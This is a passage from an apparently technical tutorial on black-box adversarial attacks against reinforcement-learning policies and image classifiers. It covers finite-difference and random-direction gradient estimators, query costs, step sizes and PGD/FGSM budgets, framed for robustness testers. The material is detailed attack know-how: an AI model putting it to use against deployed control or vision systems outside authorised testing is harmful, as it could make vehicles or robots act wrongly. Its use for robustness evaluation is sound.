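| 0.01 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| 0.004 | 1.93 | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| 0.001 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0 |

In the last row, both probes return 1.01 after rounding, so the policy looks completely flat. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the same input gives the same rounded score every time. (Averaging would help if the errors were random.)

The error bound of Pan and colleagues contains only the Taylor term, so by that bound alone the smallest possible h would be best. *Prior Convictions* more realistically treats the probe size as something to tune, and warns that limited precision and noise make small probes unreliable.

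τ can be larger because the margin subtracts one score from another, so its error can be twice that of a single score. Large scores can also raise τ, because 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. If every action is worth about 100, the rounding error is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, even when the differences between actions are tiny.

Wang and colleagues used h = 0.0001 on the delivery vehicle's seven readings, each scaled to between 0 and 1. If τ is 10⁻⁷ and C is 1, this h is well below the best value, but the error in the gradient estimate is only about 0.001. Their single-step attack did nearly the same damage with estimated gradients as with true ones, averaged over 52 recorded trips. This is good evidence that finite differences work with few inputs and precise scores, but the result may not hold for images or rounded scores.

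In practice, the attacker doesn't know C. An h ten times too large multiplies the largest possible error by about 33, while one ten times too small multiplies it by about 7, so with a known τ it is safer to guess low. Shi and colleagues offer a search that needs τ but not the curvature. For one-sided differences, it computes

$$r = \frac{|L(x+4h) - 4L(x+h) + 3L(x)|}{8\tau}$$

The combination in the numerator cancels the loss and its slope, leaving roughly $6L''h^2$. The ratio therefore compares the effects of curvature and rounding. If r is below 1.5, rounding dominates and the search multiplies h by 4. If r is above 6, curvature dominates and the search divides h by 4. Once the search has found a value of h that is too small and one that is too large, it tries their midpoint.

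For the value of A with two-decimal scores, the search starts at h = 0.082. The three rounded scores are 1.93, 1.19 and 1.01, which give r = 0.20/0.04 = 5, so the search accepts this h. It is close to the best one-sided h, 0.065.

*On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) uses a separate step size h for each input, since the loss may curve sharply in one and hardly at all in another. This is practical for seven vehicle readings. For an image, a tester would do better to search for h on a few pixels and use a typical value for every pixel.

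### Limits set by the image format

If the interface accepts only 8-bit image files, the smallest possible probe is one grey step, 1/255, or about 0.0039. With a probe of 0.0001, every estimated slope would be zero. The smallest possible probe is close to the best h for 32-bit scores when C = 1, so the 8-bit format adds little error in that case.

The probe should also be a whole number of grey steps. If the attacker sets h = 0.005, the file stores a change of 0.0039, so dividing by 0.005 underestimates the slope by about a fifth.

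Pixels that are already black or white cause another problem, because one of the two central-difference probes would fall outside the allowed range. If the interface clips that probe back into range, the two probes are only h apart but the formula still divides by 2h, which halves the estimate. Using the one-sided formula for those pixels avoids this.

### When the sign is enough

FGSM and the usual form of PGD under a limit on the largest change use only the sign of each slope, so estimating a slope as 2.17 instead of 1.92 makes no difference. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that taking signs reduces the effect of errors in individual slopes.

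The estimate can have the wrong sign only if its error is larger in magnitude than the true slope. With exact scores, this can happen only if the loss switches between rising and falling within the probed interval. In the example, A's value always rises with $x_1$, so both formulas give the right sign at any h. Suppose instead that a robot's torque equals one sensor reading, and the loss is the squared distance to a target torque of 0.5. At a reading of 0.46, the slope is −0.08. A one-sided probe with h = 0.1 moves the reading past the target to 0.56, where the loss is higher, so the estimate is +0.02. The central estimate is −0.08, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

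Sign errors in the estimated gradient usually occur on the inputs that affect the loss least, because a sign can be wrong only if the estimation error is larger than the slope's absolute value. If every sign is right, a small signed step of size ε changes the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Each wrong sign reduces that change by about 2ε times the absolute slope for that input.

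*Prior Convictions* tested how many signs an attack can get wrong and still succeed. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry attacked an image classifier with one signed step at ε = 0.05, setting a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% were correct overall, and the step made roughly a fifth of the progress of one with every sign correct. The classifier still mislabelled more than 60% of 1,000 images, because the small effects of its 268,203 inputs add up. An attack on a policy with few inputs tolerates much less error in the signs. In the two-input example at a budget of 0.05, the attack fails if the sign of $x_2$ is wrong.

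Having many inputs also makes each slope smaller and harder to measure. For the Pong policy whose two best actions differ by 0.04, an attacker can close the gap with ε = 0.001 across 28,224 pixel values only if the absolute slopes of the gap add up to about 40, an average of 0.0014 per pixel. If the policy returns scores rounded to two decimals, even turning one such pixel from black to white would usually leave them unchanged. With a rounding error of 10⁻⁷, a probe of 0.004 changes the gap by about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which the attacker can measure. Two-decimal rounding would therefore stop most attacks that probe this policy one pixel at a time, but the policy would be just as vulnerable to an attacker who has the weights.

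*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) gives a threshold for this problem. Finite differences can no longer guarantee an accurate enough gradient once its length falls below

$$\frac{2\sqrt{d\,K\,\tau}}{\theta}$$

where K bounds the curvature of the loss and θ is the relative error the attacker will accept. With K = 1, τ = 10⁻⁷ and θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.003 for seven inputs and 0.21 for 28,224. A gradient spread evenly over the Pong pixels at 0.0014 each has a length of about 0.24, so it only just clears the bar. The threshold describes the worst case, and an attacker who needs only signs can often do with less.

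### The query count

The cost of one gradient estimate depends only on the number of inputs and the formula:

| Input | Number of inputs, d | One-sided, d + 1 | Central, 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| One 84 × 84 image plane | 7,056 | 7,057 | 14,112 |
| Four planes, as in Pong | 28,224 | 28,225 | 56,448 |
| Twelve planes | 84,672 | 84,673 | 169,344 |
| ImageNet classifier in *Prior Convictions* | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 |

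An attacker using the central-difference formula must also query the policy once on the clean observation to find its preferred action. Wang and colleagues call the burden of querying insignificant for their seven readings. Pan and colleagues say the full method is too slow to run in real time on images.

The paper reports 14,112 queries for images, calculated as 84 × 84 × 2. That covers one input plane, but according to the appendix of the 2019 version, the Pong and Enduro networks take four planes and the driving network takes twelve. The count appears beside budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, which the paper used only for the driving simulator, so probing every input separately would have taken 12 × 14,112 = 169,344 queries.

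The 2019 appendix doesn't explain how the attack handled the other planes. It may have altered only one plane, or each probe may have changed the same pixel in all twelve planes at once. The second method would take exactly 14,112 queries, but it would measure only the sum of the twelve slopes, so the attacker would have to apply the same change to every plane. Either method restricts the perturbation, and an attack that probed and altered every plane separately might do more damage. Comparing query counts with this paper's therefore requires knowing which inputs each attack could change.

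These figures are for one estimate at one observation. Each gradient step needs a new estimate at the new input, so ten steps on a four-plane Pong observation would take 564,480 queries, unless the attacker uses an estimator that needs fewer queries because it perturbs many input values at once. The queries within one estimate are independent, so a tester with a local copy of the policy can run them in large batches.

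## Reducing the number of queries per observation

Ten gradient steps on each of 500 frames, at 14,112 queries per gradient estimate, would take about 70 million queries. Many of these may be used on pixels that hardly affect the policy's choice of action.

### Probing only the steep pixels

Pan and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called adaptive sampling finite difference, or SFD. It relies on steep slopes lying close together in an image, which is plausible because image networks process their input patch by patch. The method works as follows:

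1. Pick k pixels at random and estimate each one's slope by central differences, at two queries per pixel.
2. Keep the pixels whose slope has an absolute value of at least θ.
3. Estimate the slopes of their neighbours, skipping any pixel already probed.
4. Keep the neighbours that reach θ, move on to their neighbours, and repeat for n rounds.

Every pixel that the search never reaches gets an estimated slope of zero.

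For example, a row of eight pixels might have slopes of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, with a threshold of 0.1. If the search starts at random on the third pixel, it continues through the fourth and fifth and stops at the sixth, finding all three steep slopes with 8 queries instead of 16. If it started on the fifth, it would miss the other two, because the paper's formal definition includes only the next pixel as a neighbour. The paper's prose refers to "surrounding pixels", however, and a tester writing their own version should probably search in all four directions. They will also have to tune k and θ, since the main text gives no values for either.

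The paper proves a condition under which SFD finds steep slopes more efficiently than random sampling. Let P be the share of all pixels whose slopes reach θ, so a randomly chosen pixel is steep with probability P. Suppose the slopes of neighbouring pixels never differ by more than β. A pixel with a slope above θ + β then always has a steep neighbour, and only pixels between θ and θ + β can lead to a miss. Let p₁ be the probability that the neighbour of one of these borderline pixels falls below θ. In each round after the first, at least a share 1 − p₁ of the probed pixels are steep, so SFD does better than random sampling if

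$$p_1 < 1 - P$$

If 10% of the pixels are steep, SFD does better as long as fewer than 90% of borderline pixels have a shallow neighbour. That condition is easy to meet if steep slopes cluster at all. The 2019 version's evidence of clustering is the gradient of a single photograph through an image classifier, so it's worth checking whether steep slopes also cluster in the policy's gradient.

The proof assumes that these probabilities are the same everywhere in the image and in every round, and it ignores pixels that the search has already probed. The proof also implies that the search slows down. Each steep pixel leads to one neighbour, so a round can never probe more pixels than the previous round kept. The reported query counts fit this pattern, with about 40 new pixels per round between rounds 10 and 20 but only about 20 between rounds 40 and 100. After a few dozen rounds, it may be better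 to restart from new random pixels.

### What the error bound allows

Pan and colleagues also bound the total error of the estimate. If S of the d pixels are steep and the search finds all of them, then

$$\sum_i |\hat g_i - g_i| \;\le\; S\,C\,h^2 + (d-S)\,\theta$$

where $g_i$ is the true slope and $\hat g_i$ the estimate. The first term is the central-difference error on the steep pixels. The second covers the other pixels, each of which may have a slope of up to θ that the estimate sets to zero.

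With d = 7,056, S = 700 and θ = 0.01, the second term alone is about 64. If the 700 steep slopes averaged 0.03, they would add up to 21. The search could therefore miss three times as much slope as it finds and still satisfy the bound, so we can infer little from the bound about the strength of the attack.

The assumption that the search finds every steep pixel is also optimistic. With 200 random starting pixels, there is a 56% chance that none lands in a given cluster of 20 steep pixels, and the search can't reach an isolated cluster from outside.

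### The trade-off in a driving simulator

The experiments are more informative than the theory. Pan and colleagues attacked a DQN in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and recorded the total reward over the first 500 frames.

| Attack | Queries per frame | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| SFD, 10 rounds | 1,233 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| SFD, 20 rounds | 2,042 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
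| SFD, 40 rounds | 3,513 | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |

(The query counts are for ε = 0.05. Those for ε = 0.10 are almost identical, with 1,234 for ten rounds.)

At the smaller budget, SFD did 63% of the full method's damage with 9% of the queries, and 94% of the damage with a quarter of the queries. At the larger budget, ten rounds were enough, and the differences between the SFD rows are probably noise.

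The perturbation budget ε matters so much partly because a signed step leaves unprobed pixels unchanged. Their estimated slope is zero, so its sign is also zero. Ten rounds probe about 617 pixels, so at least 91% of a 7,056-pixel plane stays unchanged. Doubling ε doubles the change to the probed pixels, which can make up for many slopes that were not estimated.

The results show that a partial gradient can be enough to wreck this policy. They don't include an attack that probes the same number of pixels purely at random, so they don't show how much of the reduction in queries comes from following the neighbours.

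### Moving every input at once

A second family of methods changes all the inputs in each probe. The attacker draws q random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$, each a list of d numbers, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+h\,u_j)-L(x-h\,u_j)}{2h}\;u_j$$

The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along one direction. Multiplying it by the direction assigns that rise to the individual inputs. The estimate takes 2q queries in total, regardless of the number of inputs.

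Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, chosen at random. The usual attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES) draws each entry from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. ZO-signSGD, where ZO stands for "zeroth-order" (using only function values), is a complete update rule. In the version that Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, applied to driving policies, each direction has length 1 and the differences are one-sided:

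$$\hat g = \frac{d}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+h\,u_j)-L(x)}{h}\;u_j, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$$

Here α is the step size. The factor d compensates for the shorter directions, but it makes no difference if the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient estimate. This version uses q + 1 queries.

For the two-input policy, SPSA can get the sign of a slope wrong. At (0.8, 0.5), the central-difference estimates of the margin's slopes were 2.33 and 1.00. Suppose SPSA draws the direction (1, 1) with h = 0.1. The margin is 0.489 at (0.9, 0.6) and −0.177 at (0.7, 0.4). Dividing the difference by 2h gives 3.33, so the estimate is (3.33, 3.33), and both signs are right. If SPSA draws (1, −1) instead, the same calculation gives 1.33 and an estimate of (1.33, −1.33). The sign for $x_2$ is then wrong, and the attack fails with a budget of 0.05. Averaging the two estimates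 gives (2.33, 1.00), the same as central differences, but it also takes the same four queries.

### Variance in place of a cost per input

Each probe mixes the effects of all the inputs. For directions with entries of ±1, the estimate for input i from a single direction is roughly

$$\hat g_i = g_i + u_i \sum_{j \ne i} g_j\,u_j$$

The second term is zero on average, but it can be much larger than the slope itself. Averaging over q directions reduces its variance to

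$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j^2$$

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks text-recognition software this way, notes that the number of queries doesn't depend on the image size. But for the same number of queries, the estimate is less accurate for larger images. If all d slopes are equally steep, the typical error in each with q directions is about $\sqrt{d/q}$ times the slope, so an attacker needs about d directions just to make the error as small as the slope.

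An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient can work with far fewer queries. If all slopes are equally steep, each estimated sign is correct with probability about $\Phi(\sqrt{q/d})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A signed step then has a fraction $2\Phi(\sqrt{q/d}) - 1$ of the effect it would have if every sign were correct. The table compares this with probing pixels one at a time on a 7,056-pixel image, assuming exact scores and a linear loss. The values in the second column hold on average, regardless of which pixels have steep slopes.

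| Queries | Random pixels | Random directions, all slopes equally steep | Random directions, 700 equally steep slopes and the rest zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 9% | 29% |
| 1,234 | 9% | 23% | 65% |
| 3,514 | 25% | 38% | 89% |
| 14,112 | 100% | 68% | Over 99% |

With few queries, random directions do much better than random pixels. Random directions also benefit when slopes are concentrated, because the shallow pixels add little noise and errors in their signs don't matter. SFD would reach at most 88% in the last case with 1,234 queries, and less in practice because nine in ten of its random starting pixels would be shallow. In theory, neither method is clearly better for concentrated slopes. Pan and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions, so it isn't known which is stronger against a real policy.

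Random directions also overcome much of the protection that rounding the scores provides. In the Pong example, moving one pixel by 0.004 changed the gap between the two best actions by only 6 × 10⁻⁶. Moving all 28,224 pixel values by 0.004 in random directions typically changes it by 0.001, about 170 times as much. With h = 0.05, the gap typically differs by about 0.024 between the two sides of a probe, which is enough to show even in scores rounded to two decimals, provided the loss is roughly linear over that distance.

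At ε = 0.01, closing the 0.04 gap requires only a tenth of the full signed effect. By the formula above, about 450 directions would be enough, which means 900 queries instead of the 56,448 needed for central differences.

Changing all 7,056 pixels by h at once saves queries, but it moves the observation 84 times as far in straight-line distance as changing one pixel by h, so the probe crosses more kinks and is affected more by curvature. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the NES attack's performance varied between image classifiers, probably because networks that aren't smooth made its gradient estimates unstable. If the scores are exact, reducing h helps, but a pixel in an 8-bit image can't change by less than one grey level. SPSA's directions suit such images because they can change every pixel by exactly one level, whereas rounding would distort a direction drawn from a normal distribution.

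### Updating as the estimates come in

ZOO, the 2017 attack on image classifiers by Chen and colleagues, also probes individual pixels, but changes the image without first estimating the full gradient. It picks a small random batch of pixels, estimates the slope for each by central differences, changes those pixels immediately, and repeats from the new image, so later estimates reflect the earlier changes.

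One version of ZOO also estimates the curvature at each pixel, using the two probes and the loss at the current input:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2} \approx \frac{L(x+h\,e_i) - 2L(x) + L(x-h\,e_i)}{h^2}$$

Dividing the slope by the curvature estimates how far to move. For $x_1$ in the two-input policy, the curvature of the margin is (0.389 − 0.264 − 0.077)/0.01 = 4.8, so the estimated move is 2.33/4.8 = 0.49. This is about ten times the budget of 0.05, so the curvature adds nothing useful to the sign of the slope. Curvature is more useful to an attacker looking for the smallest perturbation that works than to one with a small fixed budget.

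### Starting from an earlier gradient

The gradient usually changes only a little from one small step to the next, so estimating it from scratch each time wastes queries. *Prior Convictions* avoids this with a method from bandit problems, in which a learner improves its choices using the reward from each one. The attacker keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. At each step, they draw a random direction u, use two queries to measure the loss a short way along v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small number, and shift v towards whichever raised the loss more.

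The same paper relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. If an attacker divides an 84 × 84 image into tiles of 4 × 4 pixels and changes every pixel in a tile by the same amount, there are 441 slopes to estimate instead of 7,056, which takes 882 queries. The signed step is the same as with per-pixel estimates if all the slopes within a tile have the same sign. If their signs differ, the slopes partly cancel and the attack is less effective.

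Tiles and SFD both rely on neighbouring inputs having similar gradients. This may not hold for a robot whose observation lists a joint angle next to a velocity, but such observations are usually short enough to probe every input.

### Reusing old queries

More recent work reuses the queries themselves. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, introduce an estimator called ZoAR. (The "policy" in the title is the random choice of probes, not a policy under attack.) At each step, ZoAR makes K new queries in random directions and stores them with those from the previous N − 1 steps. If $y_m$ is the loss returned by stored query m and $u_m$ its direction, the estimate is

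$$\hat g = \frac{1}{NK-1}\sum_{m=1}^{NK}\frac{y_m-b}{h}\,u_m, \qquad b = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{m=1}^{NK} y_m$$

The one-sided formula subtracts the loss at the current input, whereas ZoAR subtracts b, the average of the stored losses. This reduces the variance of the gradient estimate and avoids the query at the current input. Using N batches instead of one reduces the variance further.

Qiu, Xie and colleagues tested it by attacking a small classifier of handwritten digits and counting the steps until the first success. With one update rule, the standard random-direction estimator needed 6,530 steps on average. Changing only the baseline b cut this to 3,260, and also reusing queries cut it to 1,100, a 5.92-fold speed-up over the standard estimator. With a second update rule that already reduces variance, the number of steps fell from 2,330 to 856, a 2.72-fold speed-up.

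Those images have only 784 pixels, so estimating a full one-sided gradient takes 785 queries. Even the fastest run used more than that, since each step takes at least one new query. ZoAR clearly improves on other random-direction methods, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats probing every pixel at this size. Its advantage should grow with the number of inputs.

Old queries also become less useful over time. ZoAR estimates the average gradient over the last N positions, and its error bound contains a bias that grows with the square of the step size. If each signed step moves every pixel by 0.01 while h is 0.004, even the previous batch was sampled around a point further away than the probes reach. The method therefore suits many small steps better than a few large ones. When the game moves to a new frame, the stored losses come from a different observation, and an attacker would have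 to test whether they still help.

A successor called ZoVH also estimates curvature. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report that in a similar attack on digits, ZoVH needed about a third as many steps as the standard estimator without query reuse, and about a quarter as many with it. It also needed fewer steps than ZoAR.

The attacks that now need the fewest queries on image classifiers don't estimate gradients with finite differences. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* trains a small network during the attack to predict how well a perturbation will work. This attack needed a median of 50 queries on a classifier of images with 3,072 inputs, and 66 and 79 on two classifiers of larger photographs. Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares, needed medians of 67, 31 and 102 on the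 same three classifiers.

The choice of loss affected the number of queries as much as the search method did. Using the difference between log probabilities instead of plain probabilities cut the new attack's average from 579 queries to 107, which is consistent with saturated probabilities barely changing as the attack progressed. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, the average rose to 1,117 queries, even counting only the 18% of images where the attack succeeded. Low counts on ordinary classifiers therefore don't reliably indicate how many queries a robust policy would need.

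### What has been tried on policies

Most of these estimators have published results only on classifiers. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) cover ZOO and SPSA in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* but explicitly leave reinforcement learning to later authors. The reported tests of ZoAR and ZoVH are on mathematical functions, digit classifiers and language-model training.

SFD has the best-documented query savings in attacks on policies. Pan and colleagues also used it in games, in robot simulations and on a small physical robot, while reusing one perturbation across frames.

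Zhang, Azad and colleagues attacked a DQN and a DDPG lane-changing policy with ZO-signSGD, and cut the average reward of both by more than 60%. They allowed up to 100 steps per observation, and most successful perturbations took fewer than 50. They don't state the number of directions q, so the query count is unknown. They call this the first zeroth-order attack on deep reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues had already used finite differences, which are also zeroth-order. The observations were positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, few enough inputs that probing each one might have been just as practical.

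### Choosing an estimator

For a short list of sensor readings, few methods do better than central differences on every input, because one wrong sign can make the attack fail. For images, the best method depends on how many queries are allowed and how the scores change with the input.

| Observation and scores | Queries per gradient step | Suggested estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 readings | 2d | Central differences on every input |
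| Image, fast local copy of the policy | 2d | Central differences, run in batches |
| Image, steep slopes in clusters, precise scores | 1,000 to 4,000 | SFD or random directions |
| Image, slopes spread widely or scores rounded | A few hundred to a few thousand | SPSA with a larger h |
| Image, many kinks, precise scores | A few thousand | Random directions with a small h, or SFD |
| Image, many small steps | Tens | A running estimate or ZoAR, after a trial on the policy |

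A tester with a local copy of the policy can choose an estimator by experiment. On a handful of observations, they compute the full central-difference gradient once and sum the absolute slopes. They then run the estimator that uses fewer queries and compute a second sum, adding the same absolute slopes for pixels whose signs it gets right and subtracting them for pixels whose signs it gets wrong. Pixels with an estimate of zero add zero to this second sum. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the share of a small signed step's effect that the reduced-query estimator preserves. If the share is 20%, an attack that fails with this estimator at ε = 0.01 might well succeed with the full gradient, so the failure is not evidence that the policy is robust.

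## Taking projected gradient steps within the budget

An estimated gradient gives the direction in which to push each input. The attacker still has to decide how far to move, and must keep the altered observation within ε of the clean one. Projected gradient descent does this with the update

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Bigl(\operatorname{clip}_{[o-\epsilon,\;o+\epsilon]}\bigl(x_k - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g_k)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

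where o is the clean observation, $x_k$ the altered observation after k steps, $\hat g_k$ the estimated gradient of the loss there, and α the step size. Each input moves by α against the sign of its slope. The inner clip pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its clean value. The outer clip keeps every input in its valid range, here 0 to 1, so a pixel with a clean value of 0.98 can only move between 0.93 and 1 when ε is 0.05.

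Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update with a plus sign because they maximise a loss. This sign is easy to get wrong. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, aims to maximise the cross-entropy between the altered and original action probabilities, but the printed algorithm climbs the negative of that quantity, which would push the policy back towards the action that was already most likely. The experiments must have used the right sign, since the attacked policies lost most of their score. Evaluating the loss after one small step is enough to catch a wrong sign.

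### The best single step

Suppose the loss is linear near the clean observation, so a perturbation η changes it by $\sum_i g_i\eta_i$. Under a limit on the largest change, the attacker can choose each $\eta_i$ separately, and each term is lowest at $\eta_i = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\eta = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

This is FGSM, which is the same as one PGD step from the clean observation with α = ε.

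Huang and colleagues also give versions for other norms. If the limit is on the straight-line length of the perturbation (the L2 norm), with $\|\eta\|_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt d$, the best step follows the gradient itself:

$$\eta = -\epsilon\sqrt d\;\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Under the L1 limit of εd, the attacker applies the whole perturbation to the input with the largest gradient magnitude, and changes the input with the next largest only if the first reaches the edge of its valid range.

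These limits are not equally strict. Ignoring the valid range, the loss falls by εd times the mean absolute slope under the L∞ limit, εd times the root mean square under L2, and εd times the largest absolute slope under L1. The largest is never below the root mean square, which is never below the mean. An L1 attack therefore has an advantage at the same ε, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that L1 attacks did the most damage. In the two-input example, with ε = 0.05 and the estimated slopes of 2.33 and 1.00, the three steps give:

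| Limit | Altered observation | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.750, 0.450) | −0.028 |
| L2 | (0.735, 0.472) | −0.037 |
| L1 | (0.700, 0.500) | −0.077 |

The L1 step is also the most conspicuous. On the delivery vehicle's seven readings, the same ε lets Wang and colleagues move one reading by 0.35, over a third of its range. They point out that this is easier to detect. (Their printed L1 formula omits the sign of the slope, so it would always raise the reading, even when lowering it would do the damage.)

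### The example in three steps

Suppose the attacker takes smaller steps in the two-input example, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02. Both slopes of the margin stay positive, so every step lowers both inputs.

| Steps taken | Observation | Value of A | Value of B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.50) | 1.012 | 0.880 | A |
| 1 | (0.78, 0.48) | 0.955 | 0.888 | A |
| 2 | (0.76, 0.46) | 0.899 | 0.896 | A |
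| 3 | (0.75, 0.45) | 0.872 | 0.900 | B |

The third step would have gone to (0.74, 0.44), but clipping stops it at (0.75, 0.45), and the policy switches to B. The three gradient estimates take 12 queries with central differences, while FGSM reaches the same point with 4 queries.

With ε = 0.03, the attack never succeeds. The margin rises with both inputs, so it is smallest at the lowest allowed point, (0.77, 0.47), where A still leads by 0.035. The smallest budget that changes the action is about 0.041. Dividing the clean margin by the sum of the slopes gives an estimate of 0.132/3.33 ≈ 0.040, which is slightly too low because A's slope in $x_1$ flattens as $x_1$ falls.

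### When one step is not enough

Repeated steps are useful when the slopes change within the budget. Suppose a policy's margin depends on a single reading x as

$$M(x) = 100\,(x-0.47)^2 - 0.02$$

with a clean reading of 0.50 and ε = 0.05. The clean margin is 0.07 and the slope is positive, so FGSM lowers the reading to 0.45. The margin there is 0.02 and the action stays the same. FGSM has jumped over the dip around 0.47 where the margin is negative. PGD with α = 0.01 goes to 0.49 and then 0.48, where the margin is −0.01 and the action changes. With several inputs, moving one can also reverse another's slope, which a single gradient can't reveal.

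Taking several steps instead of one helps less when the budget is small. Mądry and colleagues found that with a small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. On Atari policies, Qiaoben and colleagues found that one step often did at least as much damage as ten PGD steps.

A policy trained to resist attacks can look robust if it is tested with only a single gradient step. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), one such Pong policy scored 20.7 out of 21 under single-step FGSM from a random start at ε = 10/255. Thirty PGD steps at the same ε reduced its score to −17.7, close to the minimum of −21.

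For a black-box attacker using central differences, K steps take 2dK queries, so ten steps on one 84 × 84 plane take 141,120. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) cites a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 steps per image. That advice was written for attackers with exact gradients, and following it here would take about 14 million queries for a single plane. On seven vehicle readings, ten steps take only 140 queries, so there is little reason to stop at one step.

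### How large each step should be

An input can move at most Kα. If α = ε/10 and K = 10, an input that starts from its clean value reaches the edge of the budget only if its slope keeps the same sign throughout. An input that takes one step in the wrong direction ends at 0.8ε. Zhang and colleagues typically use α = ε/K against DQNs, which keeps the perturbation within the budget without clipping but leaves no extra steps to make up for a wrong one.

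Other published settings let the steps cover more total distance. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses steps of ε/4, a common choice that reaches the edge of the budget in four steps and leaves the remaining steps for corrections. The first three rows below are attacks on image classifiers, and the last two are on policies.

| Attack | ε on a 0–1 scale | α | K | Kα/ε | Central-difference queries on one 84 × 84 plane |
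|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3 | 564,480 |
| Mądry and colleagues, small colour photographs | 0.031 | 0.008 | 7 | 1.75 | 98,784 |
| Durgule, clothing images | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5 | 282,240 |
| Wang, Atari games | 0.016 | 0.008 | 7 | 3.5 | 98,784 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DQNs | Varies | ε/K | K | 1 | 14,112 × K |

An attacker can also adjust α during the run. Auto-PGD, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), starts with α = 2ε, large enough to move any input from one edge of its range to the other. At set checkpoints, it halves α and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. On 43 image classifiers, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy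 loss beat the best of six fixed-step versions 32 times. But Doldo and colleagues found that a fixed step of ε/4 beat Auto-PGD on five of seven classifiers. So it isn't clear that adapting the step size is worth the added complexity, and ε/4 is a reasonable first choice.

All of these results come from exact gradients. With noisy estimates, many small steps can waste queries. Recall the image with 7,056 equally steep pixels, where 1,234 queries in random directions give a signed step 23% of its full effect. Assume again that the loss is linear, and give the attacker ten such estimates:

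| Use of the ten estimates | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|
| Ten steps of ε/10 | 23% |
| Ten steps of ε/4, with clipping | About 42% |
| Average the estimates, then one step of ε | 65% |

With steps of ε/10, the errors never average out, because each step with the wrong sign cancels one with the right sign. On a curved loss, an averaged gradient estimate would miss the changes in slope. But if an attacker's gradients are this noisy, better estimates will probably help more than extra steps.

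If the interface stores pixels in 8 bits and the attacker rounds after every step, any step size α below half a grey level leaves the image unchanged. The attacker can avoid this by keeping an unrounded copy between steps, but the final image must still be within ε after rounding.

### Starting points and stopping

The attacker can start from a random point by shifting each input of the clean observation by a random amount between −ε and ε. The distance loss needs a random start, and with any loss, random starts let the attacker make several attempts from different points. However, an input may start farther from the edge it is heading for, so the attack may need more steps. From (0.83, 0.47), the two-input attack needs four steps instead of three. With α = ε/10 and K = 10, about half the inputs would fail to reach their edge, and the attack would lose a quarter of its effect on a linear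 loss.

Restarting seems to help only modestly against image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar, although the perturbations were far apart. On their digit classifier, accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20. A black-box attacker would need 20 times as many queries to get that 2.8-point drop.

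PGD runs that reach similar losses can still lead to different actions. Wang ran seven PGD steps from 50 random starts on each of 50,000 game states and compared the resulting action probabilities. On ordinary policies, the two most different results for a state were often far apart, but Wang recorded only that pair, so a typical pair may be much closer. Still, if some wrong actions are far worse than others, a tester has more reason to try several starts on a policy than on a classifier.

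Stopping once the attack succeeds saves far more queries than any choice of starting point. Doldo and colleagues found that, with steps of ε/4, the median number of steps to fool an undefended photograph classifier was three. The PGD code in three widely used libraries runs every step without checking whether the attack has already succeeded. For an attacker estimating gradients on one 84 × 84 plane, stopping at three steps instead of ten saves 98,784 queries, while checking the action takes one query per step.

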